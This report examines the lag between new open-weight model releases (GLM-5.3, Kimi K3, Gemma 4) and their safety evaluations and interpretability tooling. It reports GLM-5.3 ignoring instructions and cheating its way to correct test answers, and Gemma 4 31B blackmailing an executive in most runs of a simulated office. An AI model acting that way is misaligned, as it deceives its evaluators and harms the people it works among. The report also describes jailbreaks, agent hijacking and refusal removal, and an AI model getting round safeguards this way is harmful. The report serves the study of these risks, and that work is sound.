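The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of the firm's tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A test harness that checks only the final answer counts cheating as success, so someone also has to read what the model did to reach its answer, which takes longer than running the test.

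### Who tests first

Private companies are usually the quickest to test new models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored its general capabilities by 18 August, according to SemiAnalysis. That was ten days before the weights came out, so the firm must have used a hosted version. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release.

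Early tests can make a new model look closer to its rivals than later tests do. Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI later ran ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both findings may be right, since finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

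CAISI has published at least five assessments of new open-weight models since November 2025, one of them jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model | Announced | Weights public | Assessment published | Days after announcement | Days after weights | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Same day | 12 December 2025 | 36 | 36 | Capabilities, censorship, adoption |
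| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | Same time | 1 May 2026 | About 7 | About 7 | Mainly capabilities |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Same day | 17 July 2026 | 31 | 31 | Capabilities, agent security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | 7 | 4 days before the due date | Cyber only, preliminary |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | 20 | Cyber capabilities |

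An assessment can be dated by when the testing finished or by when the findings were published. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The tests took at most 22 days, but outsiders could not act on the findings until 31 days after the model's release.

The lag between a model's release and its safety evaluation isn't clearly falling. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro about a week after the model's release, but its two evaluations of GLM models later that year took longer (CAISI, 2026). The comparison with 2025 is more encouraging. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation came out at the end of September 2025, more than eight months after the release of R1, the oldest model it covered, although it also covered newer ones.

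Narrower scope explains some of the speed but not all of it. The 2025 evaluation covered performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Kimi K3 assessment covered cyber capabilities alone and took a week. But the GLM-5.3 assessment, which also concentrated on cyber capabilities, took longer than the much broader GLM-5.2 assessment when measured from the announcement. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of scope from those of staffing, access and the time officials need to approve publication.

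Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before the weights were due, so UK AISI and CAISI could start testing early. However, they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, avoiding Z.ai's hosted service because results there might differ, especially on safeguards. An assessment done before the weights are released carries that risk, and somebody should repeat it on the released weights.

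Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights gave testers a similar opportunity. The company used the delay for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Governments have less formal access to such models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the White House's August 2026 framework for voluntary tests of hacking ability, which covers advanced US models.

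Other testers took longer to test GLM-5.3. Anthropic published its study on 29 September, 32 days after the weights came out. Irregular had published its results by 29 October. The model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published a technical note and a detailed report on 30 October, 63 days after the weights came out. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

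In early December 2026, NIST, which houses CAISI, listed no assessment of an open-weight model newer than GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 had been available since at least 11 November, so it should be recorded as "not yet assessed", with a lag of at least 24 days. However, NIST's list is incomplete. It omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, so CAISI may have published an assessment of K3.1 elsewhere.

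### What the tests found on safeguards

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured political censorship but did not test safeguards against misuse. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. These results matter to people who rely on the model's answers, but they don't show whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

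The GLM-5.2 assessment is the most informative of the five on this point. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and it still refused most when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. The jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one might have got less help than by asking plainly.

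On ten ExploitBench tasks, by contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused. These tasks ask the model to build a working attack on a piece of software, over up to 300 messages, without stating a malicious purpose. Security researchers also do this kind of work, so refusing all of it would hinder them, but attackers can make the same requests without stating their motive.

These two results explain how competent evaluators can disagree about whether the same model refuses. An evaluator who asks openly malicious questions will report good safeguards, while one who sets technical tasks will report none. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests were used. The samples are also small. Zero refusals in ten tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

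In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. The test measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or calendar entry that the model reads while working for a user. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open-weight models but worse than the US closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

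The same report includes DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in its safeguard comparisons. The safeguard results for DeepSeek V4 came 77 days after CAISI's own evaluation of the model. Capability results can arrive months before safeguard results, so the lag for "a government assessment" depends on which results are counted.

For Kimi K3, the two institutes reported only that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks during their tests. They published no refusal rate and no results on biology, jailbreaks or hijacking.

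Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 focused more directly on attackers. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of the difference is that Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers and can add filters that check what goes in and out, while nobody can force such a filter on a person who has downloaded GLM-5.3. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and benefits if open-weight models look dangerous, which is a reason to want the result repeated, though CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 helped with every exploit task.

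### Could the models do more than the tests show?

Testers may underestimate what a model can do when they hardly know it. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. Comparisons between models remain valid if these differences lower every model's score equally, but they may not, because evaluators have years of practice with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and perhaps a week with a new Chinese one.

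As precautions, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort, and it chose a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. This care helped with the mathematics prompt, but it has limits. CAISI learned that the prompt mattered because Z.ai had published it, and outside testers don't know how many other helpful prompts a developer hasn't published.

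The token budget for a test also matters. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on ten hacking scenarios with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens, and published the results three days before CAISI published its own. V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1, an older open-weight model, but it approached the scenarios differently, and the two models together could do more than either alone. Attackers can freely combine models, but most official assessments test one at a time.

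Lebovic's result also exposes a weakness in the single ability score that CAISI uses to compare models across tests. CAISI assumes that model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, that task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and that the probability of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success, so it would solve the same task 91% of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests and estimate missing scores. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32 on one set of hacking puzzles is an estimate from part of the set. But the formula rates each model's ability with a single number, so it can't distinguish between two models with equal scores that solve different tasks.

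The weakness is greatest where there is little data. CAISI fitted the formula to 15 tests and 35 models for GLM-5.2's overall score, but Kimi K3's cyber score relies on ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all involve one component of the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI therefore give that score a wider margin of error. They also put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 24%, although CAISI's own report from the same month had 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. They don't explain the gap, which a difference in settings could easily produce and which is about a third as large as the eight-point lead they report for Kimi K3.

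In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Averages can hide this risk, because someone who can run the model repeatedly needs only one success. The simulation was easier than a real network in some ways, since it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

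Private tests create a different problem, because outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or whether the setup suits the model. CAISI's tests of refusals and hijacking are private, as is PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. Keeping a test private does stop developers from training on its questions, which seems to matter. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

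Agreement between institutes is the best available evidence that these tests are accurate. In July 2026 UK AISI published its own cyber tests of open-weight models, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The short tasks range from non-technical work to expert challenges, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on them, as it had in CAISI's cyber tests, but was closer to the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2 may be weaker at long tasks, or long tasks may depend more on the setup, which the evaluators hadn't adapted to it. If the setup is the reason, estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber ability, such as Barry's six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, are somewhat too long.

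Results also go out of date quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 28 days after CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment. According to SemiAnalysis, the two models share the same base model, so the large gain in attack ability that Japan's institute found came from later training. By October, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported that GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's restricted hacking-capable model. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 had scored less than half as high as that model on ExploitBench. A safety assessment of one version is weak evidence about the next, even when most of the training is the same.

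### Testing with and without safeguards

Most assessments test a model as its developer released it. For an open-weight model this leaves out much of the risk, because anyone can remove the refusals. The Safety Gap Toolkit measures what such a test misses. Dombrowski and colleagues first estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly on a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in $E$ between the altered model and the original. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests, $E$ is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If removing its refusals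 raises compliance to 95%, $E$ rises to 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the gap is 0.72.

The table shows $E$ for biology before and after each method of removing refusals, calculated from Dombrowski and colleagues' published rates. "Further training" here means training on harmful examples. The gap uses whichever method gave the higher score, since an attacker can choose either one.

| Model | Original | Further training | Abliteration | Safety gap |
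|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | No result | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | No result | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
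| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. That is true across the whole range, but the growth is uneven. In Llama, the gap doubles between 1B and 8B, then shrinks slightly at 70B because the original 70B model already complied with 18% of the biology requests. The 405B figure might well have been higher if abliteration had worked on that model. In Qwen2.5, the gap stops growing at 32B.

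The gap between original and altered models also grows for different reasons in the two families. The original Llama models nearly all refuse, so their gap grows mainly because larger altered models contain more knowledge and comply more. The small Qwen models refuse very little even before they are altered. The original 1.5B model complied with 75% of the biology requests, compared with 21% for the original 72B model. About 60% of the growth in Qwen's gap between those two sizes comes from better refusals in the original model, and the rest comes from a more dangerous altered model.

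A small gap can therefore mean that the original model's safeguards were weak. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of only 0.10 because its safeguards did little. GLM-5.2 would probably also have a small gap at developing exploits, where CAISI recorded no refusals to remove. The altered model's own score is a better guide to the size of the risk than the gap, which shows how far a test of the original understates it.

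The score is rough. Guessing on a test with four options gives 25%, so a model that complied with every request but knew nothing would still score 0.25. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model does as well on dangerous requests as on harmless questions about the same subject. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it does worse on dangerous requests, their measure overstates the danger. They chose it because they knew of no test with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers, and publishing one would be a risk.

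They also found that safeguards can weaken by accident. After further training on 1,000 conversations with only harmless answers, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% of the biology requests, up from almost none. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could weaken its safeguards this way without noticing, and an assessment of the original model would not show the change.

Later evaluators have only partly adopted the practice of testing both versions. CAISI did not test any model with its built-in refusals removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. It did switch off the outer filters on the closed US models to measure their abilities, then switched them back on to test safeguards. The Kimi K3 assessment also measured the closed models' abilities with these filters off. Fasano and colleagues tested both GLM-5.3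 and a version of it without restrictions.

Testing an altered version would not have to add much time. An altered GLM-5.3 was on sale 17 days before CAISI published its assessment of the model. A laboratory could also make its own with the toolkit, although Dombrowski and colleagues put the toolkit's limit at about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end graphics chips. The largest current models would need more hardware or changes to the software. The laboratory would also have to check that the alteration hadn't damaged the model.

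## Why do some techniques arrive in days and others in months?

How quickly a technique arrives depends mostly on how much demand there is for it and how much checking it needs. The amount of compute a tool needs affects how much of the model it covers more than it affects when the first version appears. For some tools, the model's size largely determines whether outsiders can build them.

### One model, many dates

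Gemma 4 is a good test case because several kinds of tool exist for it and none of its versions is very large. Google launched it on 2 April 2026 (Google, *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*, 2026). The four versions are E2B, E4B, 31B and a 26B "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token (Willison, *Gemma 4*, 2026).

The first outside result was a ranking on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) reported on launch day that the 31B model was third among open models there. Arena presumably had the model before the public did. Its ranking measures which answers people prefer, not safety.

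Reddit users reported getting past Gemma 4's refusals within hours, some with prompts and some by altering the weights. Their reports don't show when others could first download an altered copy. 10a Labs' count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* doesn't show this either, because it ends in early March.

Also on 2 April, Anthropic published a study of "emotion vectors" in its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are directions in the activations that represent emotions such as fear or calm. By the end of the month, Hsieh had computed nine of them for Gemma 4 E4B (*Replicating Anthropic's Emotion Vectors on an Open-Source 4B Model*, 2026). Since the method and the model came out on the same day, the method lag and the availability lag were the same, at most 28 days. Hsieh didn't test whether adding the vectors changes the model's behaviour. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*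 (2026) tested this on the 31B model in May.

Independent safety tests came later. In June, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compared how well Gemma 2, 3 and 4 resist attacks. In October, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) included the 31B model. Google's own *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), dated July, states that the models went through the same safety evaluations as the company's closed Gemini models.

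| Tool or test | First known version | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| General ranking | Arena, 2 April | 0 |
| Refusal removal | Reddit reports | Possibly 0, unconfirmed |
| Emotion vectors, no steering test | Hsieh, E4B, April | 0–28 |
| SAEs | Kruger, 31B, by 4 May | At most 32 |
| Emotion vectors with a steering test | *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, 31B, May | 29–59 |
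| Independent safety study | *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, June | 60–89 |
| SAE suite from Google | None by mid-October | At least 195 |

Earlier versions of any of these may exist, and the dates are too imprecise to show whether the first vectors or the first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came out sooner.

### Cost

Suppose that each activation in a small model has 2,560 numbers and that each number takes two bytes. A researcher who makes a steering vector from 500 short texts, keeping one activation per text, needs

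$$500 \times 2{,}560 \times 2 = 2{,}560{,}000 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.6 \text{ megabytes per layer}$$

An SAE learns from the activation of every token. Training one on a billion tokens means processing

$$10^9 \times 2{,}560 \times 2 = 5.12 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} \approx 5 \text{ terabytes per layer}$$

That is two million times as much data. The difference in computing is smaller, because the model has to process all of each text even if the researcher keeps only one activation. If the 500 texts average 100 tokens, the model processes 50,000 tokens for the vector and 20,000 times as many for the SAE.

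Vectors take few resources to make, even from a large dataset. *Emotion Geometry* used 171,000 stories and kept one activation of 5,376 numbers per story at each of 11 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used less data, making steering vectors for 334 concepts from 96 texts each.

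The time needed to make an SAE varies widely with the number of layers and training tokens. Kroonen AI made its one-layer SAE in four hours using only about 50 million training tokens, according to its release page, *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*. The graphics card collected activations at about 5,440 tokens per second, so collecting them for a billion tokens would have taken a little over two days, plus the time to train the SAE.

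Running the model once gives the activations of every layer, but each layer needs its own SAE. Kruger's 60 SAEs for Gemma 4 31B take up 104 gigabytes. Based on the dimensions he gives, they contain about 28 billion parameters, almost as many as the model itself.

Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, about 21,000 times the 5 terabytes in the example above, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The first Gemma Scope needed about 22 petabytes and over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

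The order in which techniques reached Gemma 4 did not follow the compute they require. SAEs need much more compute than vectors but did not arrive much later, and the first were online at most 32 days after the model. Safety tests require no training, yet the first independent safety study took at least 60 days. Compute does explain why individuals so often stop at one layer, and why a suite on the scale of Gemma Scope 2 has to come from a large company.

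### Software

To read or change activations, software usually attaches a hook to a named part of the model. A hook is a small function that runs whenever that part produces its output. Kroonen AI's example code looks for layer 16 in a list called "layers", then for "mlp" within that layer. The code can't find the right part if another developer uses different names, or puts the text layers inside a larger model that also handles images.

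TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, used to deal with this by rewriting each model in the library's own standard form. By version 2.0 it covered roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 instead keeps the original code from the Transformers library and adds an adapter that translates the names. Each architecture, or arrangement of a model's parts, needs one adapter, so a new model may need no new code if its architecture already has one. The library now supports over 9,000 models from more than 50 architecture families, according to TransformerLens.

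An unfamiliar architecture takes more work to support. Most models pass one list of numbers per token from layer to layer, but Gemma 3n, an earlier Google model, passes four, so TransformerLens has a special component for it. In Gemma 4's two small versions, as Willison explains, each layer receives its own small set of extra numbers for every token. Software that follows information from one layer to the next will miss this input unless someone adds support for it.

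In *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, TransformerLens contributor huseyincavusbi wrote one adapter for all four Gemma 4 versions. It turns on the mixture-of-experts parts only for the 26B model. The adapter was still waiting for approval in the last available record, which is undated.

People who needed only basic access to Gemma 4 didn't have to wait. Hsieh's code runs on version 5.5.0 of Transformers, and *Release v5.5.0* lists Gemma 4 among that version's additions. The same library is enough to compute a steering vector, train an SAE or remove refusals, so software doesn't explain why some of these techniques arrived before others.

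Other projects have reduced the work needed for each new model. nnsight, a library from the research project NDIF, attaches to a model's original code, and its companion nnterp gives the main parts of different models the same names. Chanin and colleagues reported that Neuronpedia was using nnsight for gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B in January 2026.

Neuronpedia then built its own software, interp-engine, which Johnny Lin released on 31 August 2026 (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). It offers the same 34 places to read or change a model, across models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. It's built on vLLM, and Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. He also compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those tools. A researcher using one of them could have published a wrong result without seeing an error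 message.

Circuit tracing depends more on software than the other techniques do. It produces a graph of which features cause which others as a model answers. Anthropic published the method on 27 March 2025, with examples from its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Piotrowski, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, built an open version called circuit-tracer. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced it on 13 June, and Neuronpedia displayed graphs for the open model Gemma 2 2B. The method lag was therefore at most 78 days.

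At first, circuit-tracer worked only with selected models. Version 0.3.1 accepts any model in the Transformers library if the user supplies a short mapping of its parts. Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing for Gemma 3 with this version on 28 January 2026, 322 days after Google released the model.

Better software has moved the bottleneck in circuit tracing to training, because even with the mapping, the method needs transcoders trained on each model. For Gemma 3, these came with Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues found that transcoders spanning all layers give simpler graphs than separate ones for each layer, but a naive implementation needs computation that grows with the square of the number of layers. They reduced this with more efficient code and by starting from SAEs they had already trained, but still made the all-layer version only for the 270M and 1B models.

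### Size

The largest model with an SAE on Neuronpedia's list is Llama 3.3 70B, and Kimi K3 is 40 times as large. Loading such models isn't a software problem, since Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists Transformers support for the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 as added on 29 October 2026.

Memory is the main barrier. Gemma 4 31B takes up about 15.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and *Emotion Geometry* ran it on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. At the same precision, a trillion-parameter model needs about 500 gigabytes and Kimi K3 about 1,400, not counting memory for the text they are processing.

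Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking shows what it takes to train an SAE at this scale. The company spread the model over eight graphics processors (GPUs) and modified a fast serving program to save activations as the model read text. This was fiddly because such programs mix pieces of unrelated texts together to save time, so the activations have to be sorted afterwards. Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten groups processed three billion tokens in about six hours, or roughly 480 GPU-hours. The activations of a single layer filled 33 terabytes even after compression.

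Larger models are more expensive to study because each token takes more computing and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs more tokens. Goodfire estimates that a useful SAE can be trained on tens of millions of tokens for a smaller model, but needs billions for one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking.

Steering vectors and refusal removal need only a few hundred texts, even for a large model, so anyone who can rent suitable hardware for a short time can try them. This fits the example of GLM-5.3, which is far too large for an ordinary computer but was on sale in altered form within days. By contrast, Neuronpedia lists no GLM models.

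Model size can't explain the differences in arrival time within Gemma 4, since hobbyists can run every version. Across models, size matters a great deal, at least for SAEs and transcoders. Faster software such as interp-engine saves time, but someone still has to pay for the memory.

### Checking

A large change in behaviour is easy to see. Somebody who has removed a model's refusals can check by asking a few questions it used to decline. Small changes are harder to interpret. For example, *Emotion Geometry* tested steering by putting Gemma 4 31B in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive. The model did so in 86% of runs without steering, 82% with calm added, 89% with desperation added and 91% with calm subtracted.

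The order makes sense, but the effects are small, and a model that already blackmails in 86% of runs has little room to get worse. The four reported conditions also don't include a random vector of the same strength, so it's hard to tell whether calm and desperation matter or whether any vector that strong would move the rate by a few points.

Claims about a model's internals need even more controls. Anthropic had found that the emotion vectors in Claude vary mainly along two axes, from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and from low to high intensity (arousal). Hsieh found the same two axes in Gemma 4 E4B, using nine emotions at one layer. *Emotion Geometry*, which used 171 emotions, also found that valence was the main axis in the 31B model, but the second axis ran from hostile to peaceful emotions. Valence was about equally strong at all 11 layers tested. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues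 (2026) examined every layer of E4B and found that valence was strong in the early layers but collapsed towards the later ones.

The differences could come from the models' sizes, the stories or the choice of emotions. The claim that Anthropic's result carries over to Gemma 4 is well supported for valence, at least in some layers, but doubtful for the second axis. Three groups took about three months to reach these findings.

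Checking an SAE can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Kruger reports that simple classifiers predicted his features' labels with 99.3% accuracy, but only 35.8% of labels held up on new text. The 99.3% applies only to "high-confidence" features, and classifier accuracy makes up 35% of the confidence score, so he had partly selected the features for doing well on the test he then reported. He was right to publish both figures, because the first alone would have been very misleading. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

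Reusing old test material causes a similar problem in safety evaluations. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment* used an automated search to evolve a varied set of attack prompts for each model. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. But the prompts evolved against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, so reusing them would have made Gemma 4 look about five times as resistant as the new search did. Attacks asking Gemma 4 for misinformation succeeded 52.8% of the time, far above its average. The study repeated each search only three times, so the exact rates are uncertain.

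In the MLCommons benchmark, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average across all the systems tested, but lowered it for Gemma 4 31B. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment* gives a reason not to assume that new attacks on Gemma would fail too. Searching for new attacks takes longer than running old ones, which is probably part of why careful safety studies appear after the first scores.

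### Incentives

Altered models are useful to anyone who wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse, while an SAE is useful mainly to researchers. The figures on use are patchy but consistent with this. 10a Labs reported that other people uploaded 73 copies of one altered model that a company had commissioned, whereas Kroonen AI's release page showed nine downloads of its SAE in a month. Copies and downloads are different measures, and most altered models surely attract less interest than that one. Still, models with their refusals removed have a large audience, and NPR reported in May 2026 that removing refusals had recently become much more popular.

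Researchers also compete for credit. Hsieh describes his work as the first independent replication of Anthropic's result on an open model, and *Emotion Geometry* calls itself the first "full-scale" one. Including van der Ben and colleagues, at least three groups had applied the same new technique to Gemma 4 by the end of June. Being first, even with limited work, brings much more attention than repairing somebody else's SAE, so a fashionable technique can reach a new model quickly and in several unfinished forms.

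Google's choices show how much a developer's plans matter. Google has the money and expertise to make SAEs for Gemma 4, and it made them for the two previous generations. But its interpretability team has given SAEs lower priority, and no suite had appeared after 195 days. Neither cost nor software convincingly explains that absence. Incentives also fit the early refusal removal and the rush to replicate emotion vectors, so of the five explanations, they probably account for most of the Gemma 4 dates.

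Grants and donations take longer to have an effect, because they pay for shared tools that make later ports faster. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and the SAE training library SAELens, raises money from the public and points out that new architectures come out every month. Someone has to adapt the tools to each one, whether or not the result is interesting enough for a paper.

### Developers, funded researchers and volunteers

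The table compares the three groups on the cases found so far. Small companies such as Kruger's and Goodfire don't fit neatly into any one group.

| | Developers | Funded researchers | Volunteers, or funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Anything from the same day to a year | One to two months for Decode's Gemma 4 SAEs | Often first, within weeks |
| Coverage | Usually every layer | Often one to three layers | From a few vectors to every layer |
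| Documentation | Technical papers, tutorials and quality measurements | Good software guides and browsable features | Uneven, often without quality measurements |
| Upkeep | No promise of tools for the next model | Regular updates, as long as money lasts | Often a single release |

Developers are the least predictable on speed, but they have the best coverage and document their work more thoroughly. McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction on about two million tokens (2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each). Decode's Gemma 4 SAEs had looked better than they were because they were measured on only seven short texts.

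Even a developer's suite often needs outside help before most people can use it. When Neuronpedia announced its pages for Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026, some models still lacked browsable features and descriptions. The team hoped to finish by 14 February, about 11 months after Gemma 3 came out. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reported in May that Neuronpedia had added Qwen-Scope for only one middle layer in each of three Qwen3.5 models. Researchers can download Qwen-Scope for the other layers but have to run it themselves.

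Funded researchers have the strongest record of maintaining their tools. Decode has released a sixth major version of SAELens, with a guide for users moving from the fifth, and Lin plans to keep adding models to interp-engine and to repeat its accuracy checks. Their coverage of each model is more limited. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers layer 30 of the 31B model, and Neuronpedia shows his SAE for layer 17 of E2B. At one point visitors could browse the 31B features but couldn't run new text through them. Chanin develops SAELens for Decode, so the SAEs under his own name may not be volunteer work.

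Volunteers and people with no known funder produced the first emotion vectors for Gemma 4 and the first SAE for Qwen3.5. Their documentation varies widely. Hsieh clearly lists his limitations, including that he didn't run a steering test and that Gemma wrote the stories he used for testing. Kroonen AI's page gives detailed training settings but doesn't report variance explained. It also doesn't include a second SAE that the company trained on a fine-tuned version of the model, so anyone who wants to repeat the comparison between the two has to train that SAE themselves.

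The groups often depend on one another. Lin and Chanin invite outsiders to train Natural Language Autoencoders for more models, improve the method and design tests that are hard to game. The tests may be the most urgent, because the autoencoders sometimes produce made-up explanations, and one trained for a new model is of little use if nobody can tell when it is wrong.

### AI coding agents

Ports now often involve AI, but there's little evidence on how much time it saves. Lin built interp-engine with what he calls "carefully directed and validated AI assistance" and expects researchers to use interp-engine through their own agents. He doesn't say how long the work would have taken without AI.

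Hsieh describes his team as one researcher and one AI assistant, but his 30 minutes is only the time the finished scripts took to run. Generating the stories took about 20 minutes and extracting the vectors took 10. The figure leaves out the time spent writing and debugging the scripts, which a coding agent would shorten.

The clearest benefit in these cases is that models can write the text. Gemma 4 E4B itself wrote Hsieh's 1,002 stories, and a small Google model wrote the 171,000 for *Emotion Geometry*. People would have needed weeks to write the first set and many years to write the second.

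Maintainers also see a risk in coding agents. Lin and Chanin ask contributors to use AI "as a copilot, not the director", rather than paste in a task and send back whatever the agent produces. Submitting agent output this way could shorten the wait for the first upload but leave more for others to check. None of these projects has timed the same port with and without an agent, so it is unknown how much time an agent saves, if any.

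## Do researchers move to the new models once the tools exist?

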